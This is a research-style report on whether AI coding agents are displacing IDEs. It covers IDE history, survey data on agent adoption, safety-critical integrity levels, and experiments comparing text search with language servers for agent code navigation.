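# AI coding tools, the traditional IDE, and verified code in safety-critical software

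## What an IDE does, what coding agents do, and what makes software safety-critical

An integrated development environment (IDE), such as Visual Studio Code (VS Code), IntelliJ IDEA or Eclipse, is a program for writing other programs. It combines tools that a programmer would otherwise start separately. Since about 2025, coding agents have taken on much of the same work. A coding agent is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that runs in a loop with tools to search, read, edit and run code until a task is done. Some developers who use agents say they no longer open an editor. Whether developers still use one becomes a safety question when the code steers an aircraft or doses a patient, because somebody has to show that such code is right before anyone may rely on it.

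### The parts of an IDE and where they came from

An IDE has five main parts. The editor holds the text of the program. Code intelligence features use the program's structure to complete half-typed names, jump from a use of a function to its definition, list every place that uses it, rename it safely everywhere, and underline errors. The debugger runs the program and pauses it at a chosen line so the programmer can inspect its values. Build tools turn the text into something a computer can run. Version control records who changed what and lets a team combine or undo changes.

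IDEs became possible once programmers could type at a terminal instead of handing in their work on punched cards or paper tape. Dartmouth BASIC, created in 1964, combined editing, file handling, compiling and running in one system controlled by typed commands. In the 1970s Softlab, a Munich company, developed Maestro I, which eventually reached 22,000 installations. The landmark IDE on personal computers was Turbo Pascal, which Borland released in November 1983 and sold by mail order for $49.95. With most rival products, programmers had to leave the editor, run a compiler, wait, and then run a linker to join the pieces. Turbo Pascal kept everything in memory, so programmers could quickly run the code they had just edited. In 1996 Microsoft added IntelliSense, a pop-up list of names the programmer could type next, to Visual Basic.

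Code intelligence took a lot of work to build because every editor needed its own model of every language. Microsoft's *Language Server Protocol* gives the example of C++. Eclipse is written in Java, so its C++ support is too; the same support would have to be written in TypeScript for VS Code and in C# for Visual Studio. Supporting ten languages in five editors would take fifty implementations. A language server is a background program that analyses code in one language and answers queries from any editor through a common set of messages, so ten servers and five editor connections are enough. To find a definition, the editor sends the file and the cursor's position, and the server returns the file and position of the definition. The VS Code team had connected two servers, for C# and TypeScript, before it worked out a common protocol, the Language Server Protocol (LSP). *Codenvy's New Language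 Server Protocol Reduces Programmer Envy* (Taft, 2016) reports that Codenvy, a maker of online workspaces for developers, announced the protocol's adoption together with Microsoft and Red Hat on 27 June 2016. Red Hat (2016) listed completion, go to definition and refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) among its features.

The protocol separated code intelligence from the editor. Its messages don't require a person at a keyboard, which mattered little at the time but means that an agent can send the same query.

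### From inline suggestions to agents

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) sorts AI coding tools into three generations: inline suggestion from 2021 to 2023, conversation in 2023 and 2024, and agents since 2025. GitHub Copilot, previewed in June 2021, is an example of inline suggestion. It proposes whole lines or functions at the cursor, and the programmer accepts or ignores them. Unlike IntelliSense, which lists names that exist in the program, Copilot generates new text from a statistical model, so it can propose a function that does not exist. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, added conversation, and chat panels soon appeared inside editors. A developer could describe a bug and get back an explanation or code, but still had to insert the code and run it.

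*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) divides coding tools into two groups by whether they can execute actions. Some only propose text, either inline or in a chat. Others operate the computer by opening files across a project, running commands, reading the errors and trying again. By mid-2023 developers had plenty of assistants, but none could open a second file or run a test unprompted. For predicting what will happen to the IDE, this distinction is more useful than Farrag's three periods, because developers need an editor to use suggested text but not to use a tool that edits files itself.

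Quispe and Xu date the shift to coding agents by product releases. Devin, a commercial agent, and SWE-agent, an open-source one, arrived within weeks of each other in the spring of 2024. Cursor and Windsurf, two editors designed around AI, gained agent modes in November 2024, and Copilot followed in February 2025. Anthropic previewed Claude Code that same month and made it generally available in May. OpenAI's Codex agent came out in May and Google's Gemini CLI in June. Models also improved steeply over this period. On SWE-bench, which tests models on real bug reports from open-source projects, the best model of late 2023 resolved 1.96 percent of tasks, and by May 2025 the best result was above 70 percent. The later figure comes from a subset that people had checked for fairness, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the gap is too wide for the choice of subset to explain.

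Many of the new agents ran in a terminal, a text window for typing commands. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), a technical report on one such agent, contrasts them with earlier assistants it calls "reactive copilots," which ran inside the IDE and needed constant oversight.

The split did not last. *Agentic Education* (2026) notes that agent features are now standard in editors. Agents have also moved into editors. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists IDE extensions among the ways to use the same agent, along with a terminal, a desktop app, a web page and the chat service Slack.

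### One task, step by step

The harness is the ordinary software around the model that supplies the tools and carries out the model's requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's harness. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. If the model replies with a tool request, for instance to list the files in a folder, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a message and no tool request.

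Suppose a developer types "fix the failing tests". A typical run then goes like this:

1. Find. The agent runs the tests, reads the error output and searches the project for the files involved.
2. Read. It opens those files, and often the code that calls them.
3. Edit. It changes the lines that seem to cause the fault.
4. Test. It runs the tests again, and goes back to reading or editing if any still fail.
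5. Submit. It records the change in version control if the developer has asked for that, and may open a pull request, a proposed set of changes for others to check before the team merges it.

None of the loop's steps needs an IDE. The loop also doesn't establish that the change is correct. It stops when the model stops calling tools, and a passing test is weak evidence if the test is poor. The prompt grows with every step, and when it nears the model's limit during a long task, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that this can lose instructions from early in a conversation, and advises users to keep lasting rules in a separate file.

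People can approve each edit and command. In recent versions of Claude Code, however, interactive sessions start by default in a mode where a classifier screens most actions and blocks risky ones without asking the user. The pull request is then the natural place for a person to review the agent's work. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 456,000 pull requests from five agents in six months, across about 61,000 projects.

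To test the effect of the harness, they kept one model fixed and ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source agent, on 50 SWE-bench tasks. The share of tasks solved did not improve significantly, while later releases used nearly twice as much text and nearly twice as many tool calls. Fifty tasks are too few to reveal a small gain, but the result is a reason not to assume that more elaborate tools make an agent better.

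Some developers have stopped reading the code that AI tools write for them. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) uses "vibe coding" for work in which people judge a program by what it does when it runs, rather than by reading it line by line. The most extreme account in another review, *Vibe Coding* (2026), comes from a developer named Steinberger, who describes running about a hundred Codex agents on one project without stopping to read their output. He describes only his own practice, so his account doesn't show how common it is.

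### Three meanings of "displacing the IDE"

Researchers were already divided over the IDE's future in 2025. At a seminar recorded in *The Future of Development Environments with AI Foundation Models* (2025), one working group started from the claim that AI would revolutionise the IDE, while another treated AI as the next step in the IDE's long evolution. Such debates get confused partly because "displacement" can mean at least three things, and people easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

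AI may take over an IDE feature. For example, a developer who asks an agent to rename a function no longer uses the rename command. Experiments test whether agents still need such features by giving them the same tasks with and without a language server and comparing the results and the cost. If agents do as well with plain text search, they have replaced that piece of code intelligence. If they do better with the server, the feature is still useful, but agents use it instead of developers.

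Developers may spend less time in the editor. The best way to test this is to log the same people's hours and keystrokes before and after they start using agents. Surveys are cheaper and reach more people, but they depend on respondents' memory and on what each of them counts as "using" an IDE. A developer may also write almost nothing in the editor but still open it every day to read an agent's changes.

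Or the product may fall out of use. The signs would be fewer active users, lapsed subscriptions and, eventually, vendors giving up maintenance. Sales figures can mislead, since vendors now sell editors and agents together. 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts Cursor's revenue at $608 million between its purchase by SpaceX in mid-August and the end of September, but that sum does not show whether customers were paying for the editor or for the agents. At the end of November 2026, Cursor became Grok Build, keeping the agent harness that had made it popular, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). According to the Chinese report, its rewritten window for directing agents no longer depends on the internals of VS Code and can handle dozens or even hundreds of agents at once. The IDE remains available, and although the redesign suggests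 that the company expects people to spend more time directing agents, it does not show that the IDE is dying.

### Safety-critical software and integrity levels

Software is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people. Engineers who build it grade each function by the harm its failure could do, and this grade, called the integrity level, determines how rigorous the development must be.

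Aviation uses development assurance levels (DAL) from A, the most severe, to E. Software that moves the control surfaces of a fly-by-wire airliner is level A because its failure could bring the aircraft down. Carmakers use automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Electric power steering commonly gets ASIL D because a motor that turned the wheels by itself at motorway speed could kill, and the driver would have little chance to correct it. The usual scheme for medical devices has three classes, with C for software that could contribute to death or serious injury. The program that sets the flow of an opioid from an infusion pump would typically be class C. Industrial plant has safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest.

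The grade applies to each function, not to the whole machine. An airliner's seat-back screens may be level E while its flight controls are level A, so the same manufacturer could reasonably let agents work freely on the screens and tightly restrict them on the flight controls.

### Ways of checking code

Testing, one of the main methods of checking software, means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. For example, a tester might set the infusion pump to five millilitres an hour and measure what comes out. Testing doesn't guarantee that the program will work correctly on inputs nobody tried.

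In code review, someone other than the author examines the code before the team accepts it. A reviewer can also object that the pump should not allow such a setting.

Static analysis examines code automatically without running it. For example, it can find a flow rate that the program reads before setting it. The VS Code team built its first prototypes of the language server protocol around linters, which are simple static analysis tools.

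Static typing means checking, before a program runs, that it uses each value only in ways the value's type allows. If the programmer has given milligrams and millilitres different types, the type checker can reject a line that adds one to the other.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually checked by a computer, that a program meets its specification for every permitted input. The specification states what the program must do, precisely enough to check the program against it. For example, it might require that a pump never exceed the limit the nurse has entered. Proving that the program meets this requirement does not protect against the nurse entering the wrong limit.

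Compilers, language servers and test programs perform many of these checks, and the IDE displays the results. An agent or an unattended build machine can run the same programs just as well, so a team could give up its IDE without losing any automatic checks. Keeping the IDE also does not ensure that the team will continue to review its code.

AI can run as part of a safety-critical product, or it can be used to write the product's code. A carmaker may install a neural network that recognises pedestrians from camera images. That network runs in the moving car, so its learned parameters are part of what engineers must show to be safe. An engineer may instead use a language model to write the brake controller. The language model does not run in the car, and its output is ordinary source code that people can read, test, analyse and sometimes prove correct. The dispute over IDEs and code review,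 along with the questions of typing and proof that follow from it, concerns this second use.

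## What surveys and usage records show about developers leaving the IDE

By the summer of 2026 most professional developers were using coding agents. It is much harder to find out whether they had also stopped using an IDE. Agents run both inside and outside IDEs, and the published figures mostly cover who uses which agent and include little about which tools those people stopped using.

### How quickly agents spread

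AI tools were common among developers before agents were. *A look back before we look forward* (2026), a review of past surveys by the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, reports that 44 percent of developers used an AI tool in 2023, 62 percent in 2024 and 79 percent in 2025. Since then, the kind of tool developers use has changed more than the share who use one.

JetBrains, which makes IntelliJ IDEA and several other IDEs, surveyed more than 10,000 professional developers worldwide in January 2026. According to its report *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026), 90 percent regularly used some AI tool at work, and 74 percent had adopted one made for developers (an assistant, an AI editor or an agent) rather than just a general chatbot. The company surveyed more than 15,000 developers between May and July. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports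 that 90 percent of them used agents at work at least weekly and 68 percent used them daily.

The first two columns of the table below show the share of developers in those surveys who used each tool at work. The third comes from the Django Software Foundation's *Django Developers Survey 2026* (2026), which covers users of Django, a Python framework for building websites.

| Tool | All developers, January 2026 | All developers, May–July 2026 | Django users, May–July 2026 |
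|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18% | 39% | 35% |
| GitHub Copilot | 29% | 21% | 23% |
| Codex | 3% | 16% | 10% |
| Cursor | 18% | 12% | 11% |

Claude Code's share grew about thirteenfold in a year, from roughly 3 percent in the spring of 2025. About four in five of its users, or 31 percent of all developers, told JetBrains it was the AI coding tool they used most. Codex started later and grew about fivefold in half a year. Cursor, the only one of the four that is an editor, lost a third of its share, although more developers had heard of it in the summer than in January. Its share fell most in China, from 28 to 16 percent.

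The Django column is a useful check on JetBrains' figures. The foundation ran its survey with the team behind PyCharm, a JetBrains IDE, but gathered its 3,468 usable responses only through official Django channels, not PyCharm's. Three of the four shares are within four points of JetBrains' own, and the Codex share differs by more. However, Django users are a narrow group.

The 90 percent figure for weekly agent use is harder to accept at face value. The shares of all the tools JetBrains lists for the summer, including smaller ones such as OpenCode and Google's Antigravity, add up to about 110 percent. But many developers use more than one tool, and some use Copilot only for autocomplete. To reach 90 percent, either very few developers can overlap between tools or many must use agents that are not on the list. JetBrains counted agents "in one form or another", so respondents could have interpreted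 the question broadly.

Stack Overflow got a much lower figure at almost the same time. Its *Agents on a leash* describes a short survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April 2026, in which 59 percent used agents at work, up from 31 percent in the previous year's annual survey. Daily use rose from 14 to 37 percent. The sample included students, researchers and executives, but they don't explain the gap, because 59 percent of full-stack developers (who work on both the visible and the server side of an application) also used agents, 40 percent of them daily. The full annual survey followed on 6 October, with 30,903 responses. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 66 percent of the people who use AI used coding agents. Most developers therefore seem to use agents, and JetBrains' figure is the highest of these estimates.

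Stack Overflow's numbers also give a rough ratio of agent users to people who have stayed with autocomplete. In the 2025 survey, 31 percent used agents and 14 percent used AI only for autocomplete and similar help, a little over two to one. In April 2026, 59 percent used agents and 16 percent used only AI that does not act on its own. The 16 percent may be too low, because the chart comparing the two years seems to have swapped two of the 2025 answers. It shows 37 percent using non-autonomous AI in 2025, but in the original survey about 38 percent had no plans to use agents and 14 percent used autocomplete alone. If the 2026 answers are swapped too, the correct figure is 21 percent, and agent users still outnumber this group by nearly three to one.

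### What people still open an editor for

The best-known figure for editor use comes from Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey* (2025), which is a year older than most of the evidence in this section. In the survey, which had more than 49,000 responses, 75.9 percent of respondents used VS Code. Visual Studio followed with 29 percent, then Notepad++, IntelliJ IDEA and Vim with between 24 and 27 percent each. Stack Overflow said that paid editors with built-in AI had not overtaken VS Code or Visual Studio, which offer AI through optional extensions.

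That baseline dates from before the surge, when Claude Code was still at a few percent, so it can't show what happened afterwards. It still matters for 2026 because the shares of the top five add up to 184 percent, meaning the average respondent was already using nearly two editors. A developer who starts using an agent therefore hasn't necessarily dropped another tool.

The most direct evidence for 2026 comes from the Django survey, because the Django Software Foundation asked people how they access their AI tools. Sixty percent used a web browser, 47 percent an IDE integration and 45 percent a command-line tool, and respondents could pick several. The command line is already familiar to most Django users, since three quarters create new projects there with a standard command and only 22 percent use an IDE or editor for that. A Django developer who uses Claude Code in a terminal may well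 have an editor open too.

The same survey has figures on what the AI is allowed to do:

- 59 percent have it generate code and then apply the changes themselves.
- 56 percent use it for chat and advice.
- 44 percent let it edit files or run commands when they tell it to.
- 27 percent let it complete tasks of several steps by itself.

These groups also overlap, but the first is the important one for the IDE because people who copy generated code into a file need an editor. The sample has many beginners (30 percent had less than three years of professional experience), and it isn't clear which way that skews the result. Beginners may rely on chatbots because they haven't set up anything else, or they may never acquire the habit of using an IDE.

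Developers can also use agents inside IDEs. Thirty-nine percent of developers who use Copilot use it in a JetBrains IDE, among other places, and JetBrains has built Claude's agent, Codex, Copilot and OpenCode into the chat panel of its products. The separate 39 percent figure for Claude Code therefore can't be taken as the share of developers working in a terminal.

Most agent users also keep a fairly close watch on what the agent does. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 63 percent rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, 60 percent blocked them from changing a system without approval, and 68 percent preferred a single agent to a group. Most of these people therefore still have a reason to look at code, although this oversight doesn't require an IDE, since Claude Code can ask for approval in the terminal.

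The October results also support this. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48 percent of respondents trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, and only 7 percent trusted it for many tasks including important decisions. Stack Overflow presents this as a large rise in trust, from 31 percent of respondents the year before to more than 87 percent, but the two figures are hard to compare because the answer options changed. In 2025 people chose on a scale from high trust to high distrust, while in 2026 they chose the conditions under which they would trust the output. A cautious person who would have ticked "somewhat distrust" could now tick "I trust it for low-risk work tasks only" and count as trusting. How people use the tools is more informative. They mostly generate code in areas they already know (67 percent) and debug (61 percent), and only 20 percent use AI to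 deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems.

The April survey breaks down daily agent use by industry, which bears on safety-critical work. The share was 55 percent in financial technology and 44 percent in software development, compared with 41 percent in transport and supply chains, 38 percent in manufacturing, 36 percent in healthcare and 17 percent in energy. With 1,100 respondents across all these industries, some of the groups must be small, and a developer in healthcare may well be working on software that isn't safety-critical, such as an appointment system. Still, agents are clearly in everyday use at the kinds of companies that also make safety-critical products, and some of their output probably ends up in or near those products.

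### Traces on GitHub

Agents leave traces in the projects they work on, which researchers can count without surveying developers. In *Agentic Much?* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues searched 128,018 projects on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, for three kinds of trace: agent configuration files, instruction files that an agent reads when it starts, and commits (changes recorded in version control) that name an agent as author or co-author. Their search rules cover more than 50 agents.

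By 21 February 2026, about 12 percent of the projects had such files. Counting traces in commits as well raises the estimate to 22.2 percent, and the researchers' high estimate is 28.7 percent. Adoption had grown rapidly since March 2025. Younger projects were more likely to have adopted agents, but otherwise large and mature projects had done so about as often as small ones, which the researchers had not quite expected. Commits made with an agent's help were larger than those people made alone, and many of them added features or fixed bugs.

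The 22 percent figure is a share of projects, while the surveys count people, so the gap between them doesn't show that developers exaggerate. One contributor out of fifty is enough to mark a project as an adopter, which raises the project figure. Some use is hidden, because developers can switch off the traces in the agent's settings and many professionals work in private company code that outside researchers can't search. An instruction file shows that somebody set up an agent, but not how much they used it afterwards.

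A more basic limit is that the traces don't show which tool the developer was working in. A commit co-authored by Copilot or Claude looks the same whether the developer used VS Code, a terminal or a phone. Autocomplete inside an IDE leaves no explicit trace, as Robbes and colleagues note, so the record misses this older way of working with AI and makes the newer one more prominent. The count is good evidence that agents write a growing amount of real code, but it isn't evidence about whether developers are leaving the IDE.

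Logs recorded inside an IDE have the opposite weakness. They can show what developers type and how often they switch windows, but a developer who leaves the IDE for good drops out of the data, just like one who changes jobs or buys a competitor's product.

### Who answers the surveys

JetBrains recruited respondents for its January survey mainly through advertisements on Instagram and, in China, through the site Zhihu. About 16 percent of the responses came from its own research panel. The advertisements did not mention AI, to avoid attracting enthusiasts or sceptics in particular, and did not name the company. However, JetBrains also promoted the survey on its own social media accounts.

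It then weighted the responses, counting some people more than others so that the sample matched a target. The January targets were the number of developers in each region, their years of experience and their familiarity with JetBrains products. The summer survey used region, employment status, programming language and familiarity with JetBrains products. Adjusting for familiarity matters because a company that sells IDEs will tend to reach people who like IDEs.

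Weighting can correct only for things the company measured. If developers who are excited about agents are quicker to answer a questionnaire about tools, they will be over-represented in every region and at every level of experience, and weighting will not correct for that. The January targets also came from JetBrains' previous annual survey, so any distortion in that survey carries over. In its notes on that survey, JetBrains (2025) conceded that it could not completely rule out unexpected fluctuations in the data. I would therefore not make much of a change of two or three points between waves, but problems with weighting cannot explain a doubling like Claude Code's, especially when Django users report nearly the same share.

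Stack Overflow's sample probably leans the other way, because the heaviest agent users may never have seen the survey invitation. In 2025, 82 percent of respondents visited the site at least a few times a month. Developers who ask an agent instead have less reason to visit, and in the 2026 survey 64 percent said they visited less for simple questions. The number of responses also fell by more than a third between the two years, and fewer than half of the 2026 respondents answered the question about trust.

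JetBrains has a commercial interest in both sides of this question. A lasting need for IDEs helps it sell IDEs, and high agent use helps it sell its agents and the tools for managing them.

### What the vendors changed

Cursor's owner has gone furthest in rearranging an editor around agents. On 30 November 2026, Cursor became Grok Build, taking the name of SpaceX's existing terminal agent. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports that the terminal agent now runs on Cursor's harness but keeps its own interface. According to Faisal's *Cursor Is Now Grok Build* (2026), the company promises that the editor, existing agent sessions and support for other firms' models will keep working.

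Faisal reports that a small team using the product's own agents rewrote the application in a few weeks, when the company had expected the work to take several months. The new agent window is in open beta and currently sits alongside the editor. Because the window no longer depends on the internals of VS Code, the company could drop the editor far more easily than before, though it has given no sign that it plans to.

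JetBrains has built a separate product, Air, now in public preview, that lets a developer give tasks to several agents at once, including Claude's agent, Codex and JetBrains' own Junie. Each agent works in a container or in its own copy of the project, so it doesn't disturb the files the developer has open. JetBrains says that traditional IDEs add tools to a code editor, whereas Air was designed from the start for directing agents. Air is not centred on the editor, but it keeps part of an IDE's code analysis by giving agents information about the project's symbols and methods. The company still sells its IDEs and continues to add agents to them.

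### The argument over the end of the IDE

People who think the IDE is finished usually argue that if an agent finds the files, edits them and runs the tests, a program designed around typing has lost its main purpose, and developers will use whichever tool has the best agent. JetBrains, which makes IDEs, came close to agreeing when it wrote in its January report that a clearly better standalone tool "renders integrated stacks obsolete".

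The figures are partly consistent with developers leaving the IDE. Claude Code, which began in the terminal, overtook every other tool within about a year, while Copilot, which began as an editor extension, fell from 29 to 21 percent. JetBrains' own AI products fell from 11 to 9 percent. But these declines were in the AI bundled with the editor, and a developer who cancels Copilot and runs Claude Code in VS Code's terminal panel is still using the IDE. Cursor's decline is slightly stronger evidence of a move away from the IDE, since Cursor is itself an editor. However, its former users may have returned to plain VS Code, and without a 2026 figure to compare with the 75.9 percent, it is unclear how many did.

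The argument for the IDE's survival is that developers have more code to read and check as agents write more of it, and IDE features such as jumping to a definition or stepping through a debugger help with reading code as well as writing it. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, describes verification as the emerging bottleneck in AI-driven development. The survey answers on autopilot and trust are consistent with this argument, as is the fact that some Django users apply changes by hand.

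Surveys and usage records don't settle whether developers are leaving the IDE, because people can check code elsewhere, for instance by reading a pull request in a browser. Developers' worries about agents are also easing. Between Stack Overflow's 2025 and April 2026 surveys, the share who strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier to using agents fell from 57 to 47 percent, and the share who said the same of security fell from 56 to 44 percent. If people keep an IDE open mainly because they don't trust the agent, they will need it less as their trust grows.

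The developers most likely to have left the IDE already are those who direct several agents at once, since nobody can follow four or five streams of edits line by line. In April, 17 percent of the respondents who described their setup used several specialised agents and 16 percent used several that overlapped or worked together, while 69 percent used a single agent. Of those with specialised agents, 85 percent used them daily, compared with 54 percent of those with a single agent. Air and the new Grok Build window are designed for the sizeable minority who use several agents. Neither the surveys nor the GitHub traces can show how many of these developers still open an editor to read what the agents wrote.

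## How agents find their way through code: experiments with text search and language servers

To fix a bug, an agent must first find the few relevant lines in a project of perhaps several hundred thousand. Programmers use their IDE's code intelligence for this, but most agents search the text instead. In 2026 several research groups tested what agents gain from code intelligence, which gives some evidence about which IDE features agents can do without.

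### How editors and models complete code

When a programmer types `pump.` and the editor shows a list of possible endings, a language server has usually gone through four steps:

1. Parsing. The server turns the text into a tree that marks one line as a function definition, another as a call, and a third as a comment, which the computer will ignore.
2. Symbol table. It records every name the program declares, where the declaration is, and in which parts of the program the name is valid. This lets it keep apart two functions that share a name.
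3. Type inference. It works out what kind of value `pump` holds. If an earlier line reads `pump = make_pump()`, and `make_pump` returns a `Pump`, then `pump` is a `Pump`.
4. Index. It stores the symbols, types and references of the whole project, so that it doesn't need to read every file again for each query.

The server then looks up `Pump` and returns its members, such as `start`, `halt` and `set_rate`. "Go to definition" uses the same tables to get from a name to its declaration, and "find references" uses them to get from a declaration to every place that uses it. *Code intelligence*, the documentation for Amazon's coding agent Kiro, describes servers that analyse the code continuously, which keeps the index up to date as the code changes.

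A language model completes the line by predicting the next token, a short fragment of text. It computes a probability for each possible token from the text before the cursor and, in an editor, usually the text after it too. It picks one, adds it and repeats. The result may be `pump.stop()`, because programs with pumps often have a stop function, even though this program calls it `halt`. The language server also has limits. Many Python programs don't declare their types, and if the server can't infer a type, it can suggest few completions.

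### What text search gets wrong

Agents mostly search with grep or a similar command, which prints every line that contains a given string. Take these seven lines of Python:

```python
1  # reset() clears the alarm before a new dose
2  def reset(pump):
3      pump.alarm = False
4
5  def start(pump, timer):
6      reset(pump)
7      timer.reset()
```

A search for `reset` prints lines 1, 2, 6 and 7. They are a comment, the definition, a call, and a call to a different function that belongs to the timer. Searching for `reset(` prints the same four lines. A language server queried for the callers of the function on line 2 returns only line 6. A capable model can easily sort out four matches, but a large project may have hundreds, and every line the agent reads uses tokens.

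*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* gives much the same reason for equipping its agent with six language server tools, two for navigation and four for editing. The protocol identifies code by its position in a file, but an agent usually has only a name, so the harness accepts a file path and a symbol name and finds the position.

Text search needs no setup, works in any language, and still works when the code is too broken to parse. It also finds things the language server's list leaves out, such as the comment on line 1, which a programmer who renames `reset` to `clear_alarm` should also update.

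### A direct comparison

Makers of language server tools often advertise them as a way to save tokens, which users pay for and which fill up the model's limited context. Xu (2026), in *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, found that hardly anybody had measured this, and ran one agent harness with four sets of tools:

- text search only;
- a language server only;
- both, with the agent free to choose;
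- both, with an instruction to try the language server first.

The models were Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. The projects were the Python library requests, which fetches web pages, and two TypeScript projects, remeda and hono. The table shows the results for Opus 4.8 on requests. Precision is the share of the call sites listed by the agent that were real, and recall is the share of the real call sites that the agent listed.

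| Task | Measure | Text search only | Language server only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the files a fix must change | Success | 100% | 100% |
| | Tokens per success | 920 | 971 |
| List every call of a function | Precision | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| | Recall | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| | Tokens | 1,136 | 1,347 |
| Rename a function across files | Success | 1.00 | 0.67, or 0.83 with source lines |

Using the language server to find files slightly increased token use for Opus and more than doubled it for Sonnet. Bug reports usually name the function at fault, so one text search finds it. Only Haiku, the weakest model, used fewer tokens with the server (26 percent fewer), because it searched inefficiently with text search, using about 12,000 tokens per task. When Opus could choose, it made 50 text searches and no server queries. When instructed to use the server first, it made four server queries and 51 text searches,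 and its success rate fell to 89 percent.

The perfect precision on call sites is less impressive because Xu took the answer key from pyright, the same Python language server the agent used, which made false answers unlikely. The equal recall is harder to explain. Xu attributes the missing third to agents not searching thoroughly enough, but an agent with pyright's list only had to copy it. The answer key may be part of the reason. For example, if it included import lines, which are references but not calls, a correct list of calls would have recall below 1.

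The server helped most with ambiguous names. In hono, Xu deliberately picked functions with names such as `html` and `stream`, which also turn up in comments, tests and unrelated code. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, rose from 0.45 with text search to 0.70 with the server, and token use fell by 12 percent. For `parseAccept`, only 7 percent of the calls that the text-search agent listed were real, and the server raised F1 by 0.55. The server gave no improvement for `decodeBase64`, where text search made no false matches, or in remeda, where names are distinctive. Since hono and remeda are both TypeScript, the programming language can't explain the difference between them. Some of the pattern is arithmetic, because a method with perfect precision has little left to gain, but developers can still use it as a rule, searching the text first and querying the server if the name returns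 many irrelevant matches.

Agents already seem to follow this rule to some extent. When the three models had both tools, they used the language server for 45 to 57 percent of their searches on the call-site task and 0 to 6 percent when looking for files. Oddly, the server didn't help Opus, whose precision stayed at 0.76.

### Why the language server lost at renaming

The renaming task covered six helper functions, each used in two to six files. Agents using text search renamed all six correctly. Xu traced the language server's failures to three causes.

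The language server returned only positions, so the agent had to open each file to see the line, whereas text search prints the line. When Xu added a few source lines to each result, success rose from 0.67 to 0.83 and the number of files the agent opened per task fell from 15.2 to 3.2.

The second cause was a comment that mentioned `default_hooks()`. Pyright doesn't count comments as references because they aren't part of the running program, so the agent left the old name there. This one rename accounts for the remaining gap between 0.83 and 1.00. Xu's check included a text search for leftover names, so the outdated comment counted as a failure even though the program would still run. The comment is still a fault, since it will mislead the next reader.

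The third cause would be the most dangerous in practice, and Xu had to remove it to make the comparison meaningful. Pyright analyses files only as they are opened. If an agent queries it for the references to a function before then, it returns only the definition itself, even after a 40-second wait. Once Xu's harness had opened every source file, the same query returned 14 results. This warm-up took about 15 seconds for the 19 files of requests and would take longer in a bigger project. A TypeScript server likewise returned one result for a function used across 108 files until it finished indexing about ten seconds later. Another Python server found only 5 references where pyright found 14. In each case the agent gets a short list that looks complete, with no error message. If it changes the function based on that list, it can break callers that the list left out.

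The experiments are small, with six file-finding tasks, five or six functions per project for the call-site tests, and six renames, each run two or three times. With only six renames, one more success or failure changes the success rate by 17 points. The paper also contradicts itself in places. According to the abstract, the server failed on three quarters of the renames, but in the results it failed on a third, and the limitations section lists the editing tests as not done. The direction of the results is believable because Xu explains the mechanism behind each one, but the exact sizes will probably change with more data.

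### Giving agents structure in other ways

Besides using a language server, an agent can learn a project's structure from a prebuilt graph of its calls and other links. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study accepted at the software testing conference ISSTA, first compared two agents using the same model on 274 Python bug reports from SWE-bench Lite. For 83.2 percent of the reports, the top five guesses from OpenAI's Codex, which searches text, included every function that the real fix changed. LocAgent, which queries a graph, achieved this for 59.5 percent. The agents differ in more than their search method, so the gap doesn't show that graphs are useless.

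In a pilot on 20 tasks, Lin and colleagues gave an agent an optional call-graph tool, but it mostly kept using grep. They therefore built CodeAnchor, which analyses the project beforehand and writes a comment above each function listing what calls it and what it calls. The agent finds these comments in its ordinary text searches, so it doesn't have to choose a separate tool. With them, Codex's score rose from 83.2 to 85.4 percent, or six more tasks out of 274, and its tool calls per task fell from 35.3 to 33.7. It also read about 10 percent more input, and its first guess at the right file was slightly less accurate. Richer comments about data flow and configuration raised the extra input to 30 percent without helping the agent find more functions.

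The comments had a clearer effect on consistency. Lin and colleagues ran 50 of the tasks ten times each, and the standard deviation of the score between runs fell from about 4.3 points without the comments to 2.2 with them. That matters to developers, who normally run an agent once. However, they chose the 50 tasks partly because the two versions had disagreed on them, and the effect was weaker in large projects. To test whether better searching leads to better fixes, they took 80 tasks from the larger SWE-bench Verified set for which the two versions had named different functions, and gave both lists of functions to the same repair agent. The agent fixed 48 tasks using the lists made with the comments and 38 using the lists made without them, a difference that would come to about two percentage points over all 500 tasks.

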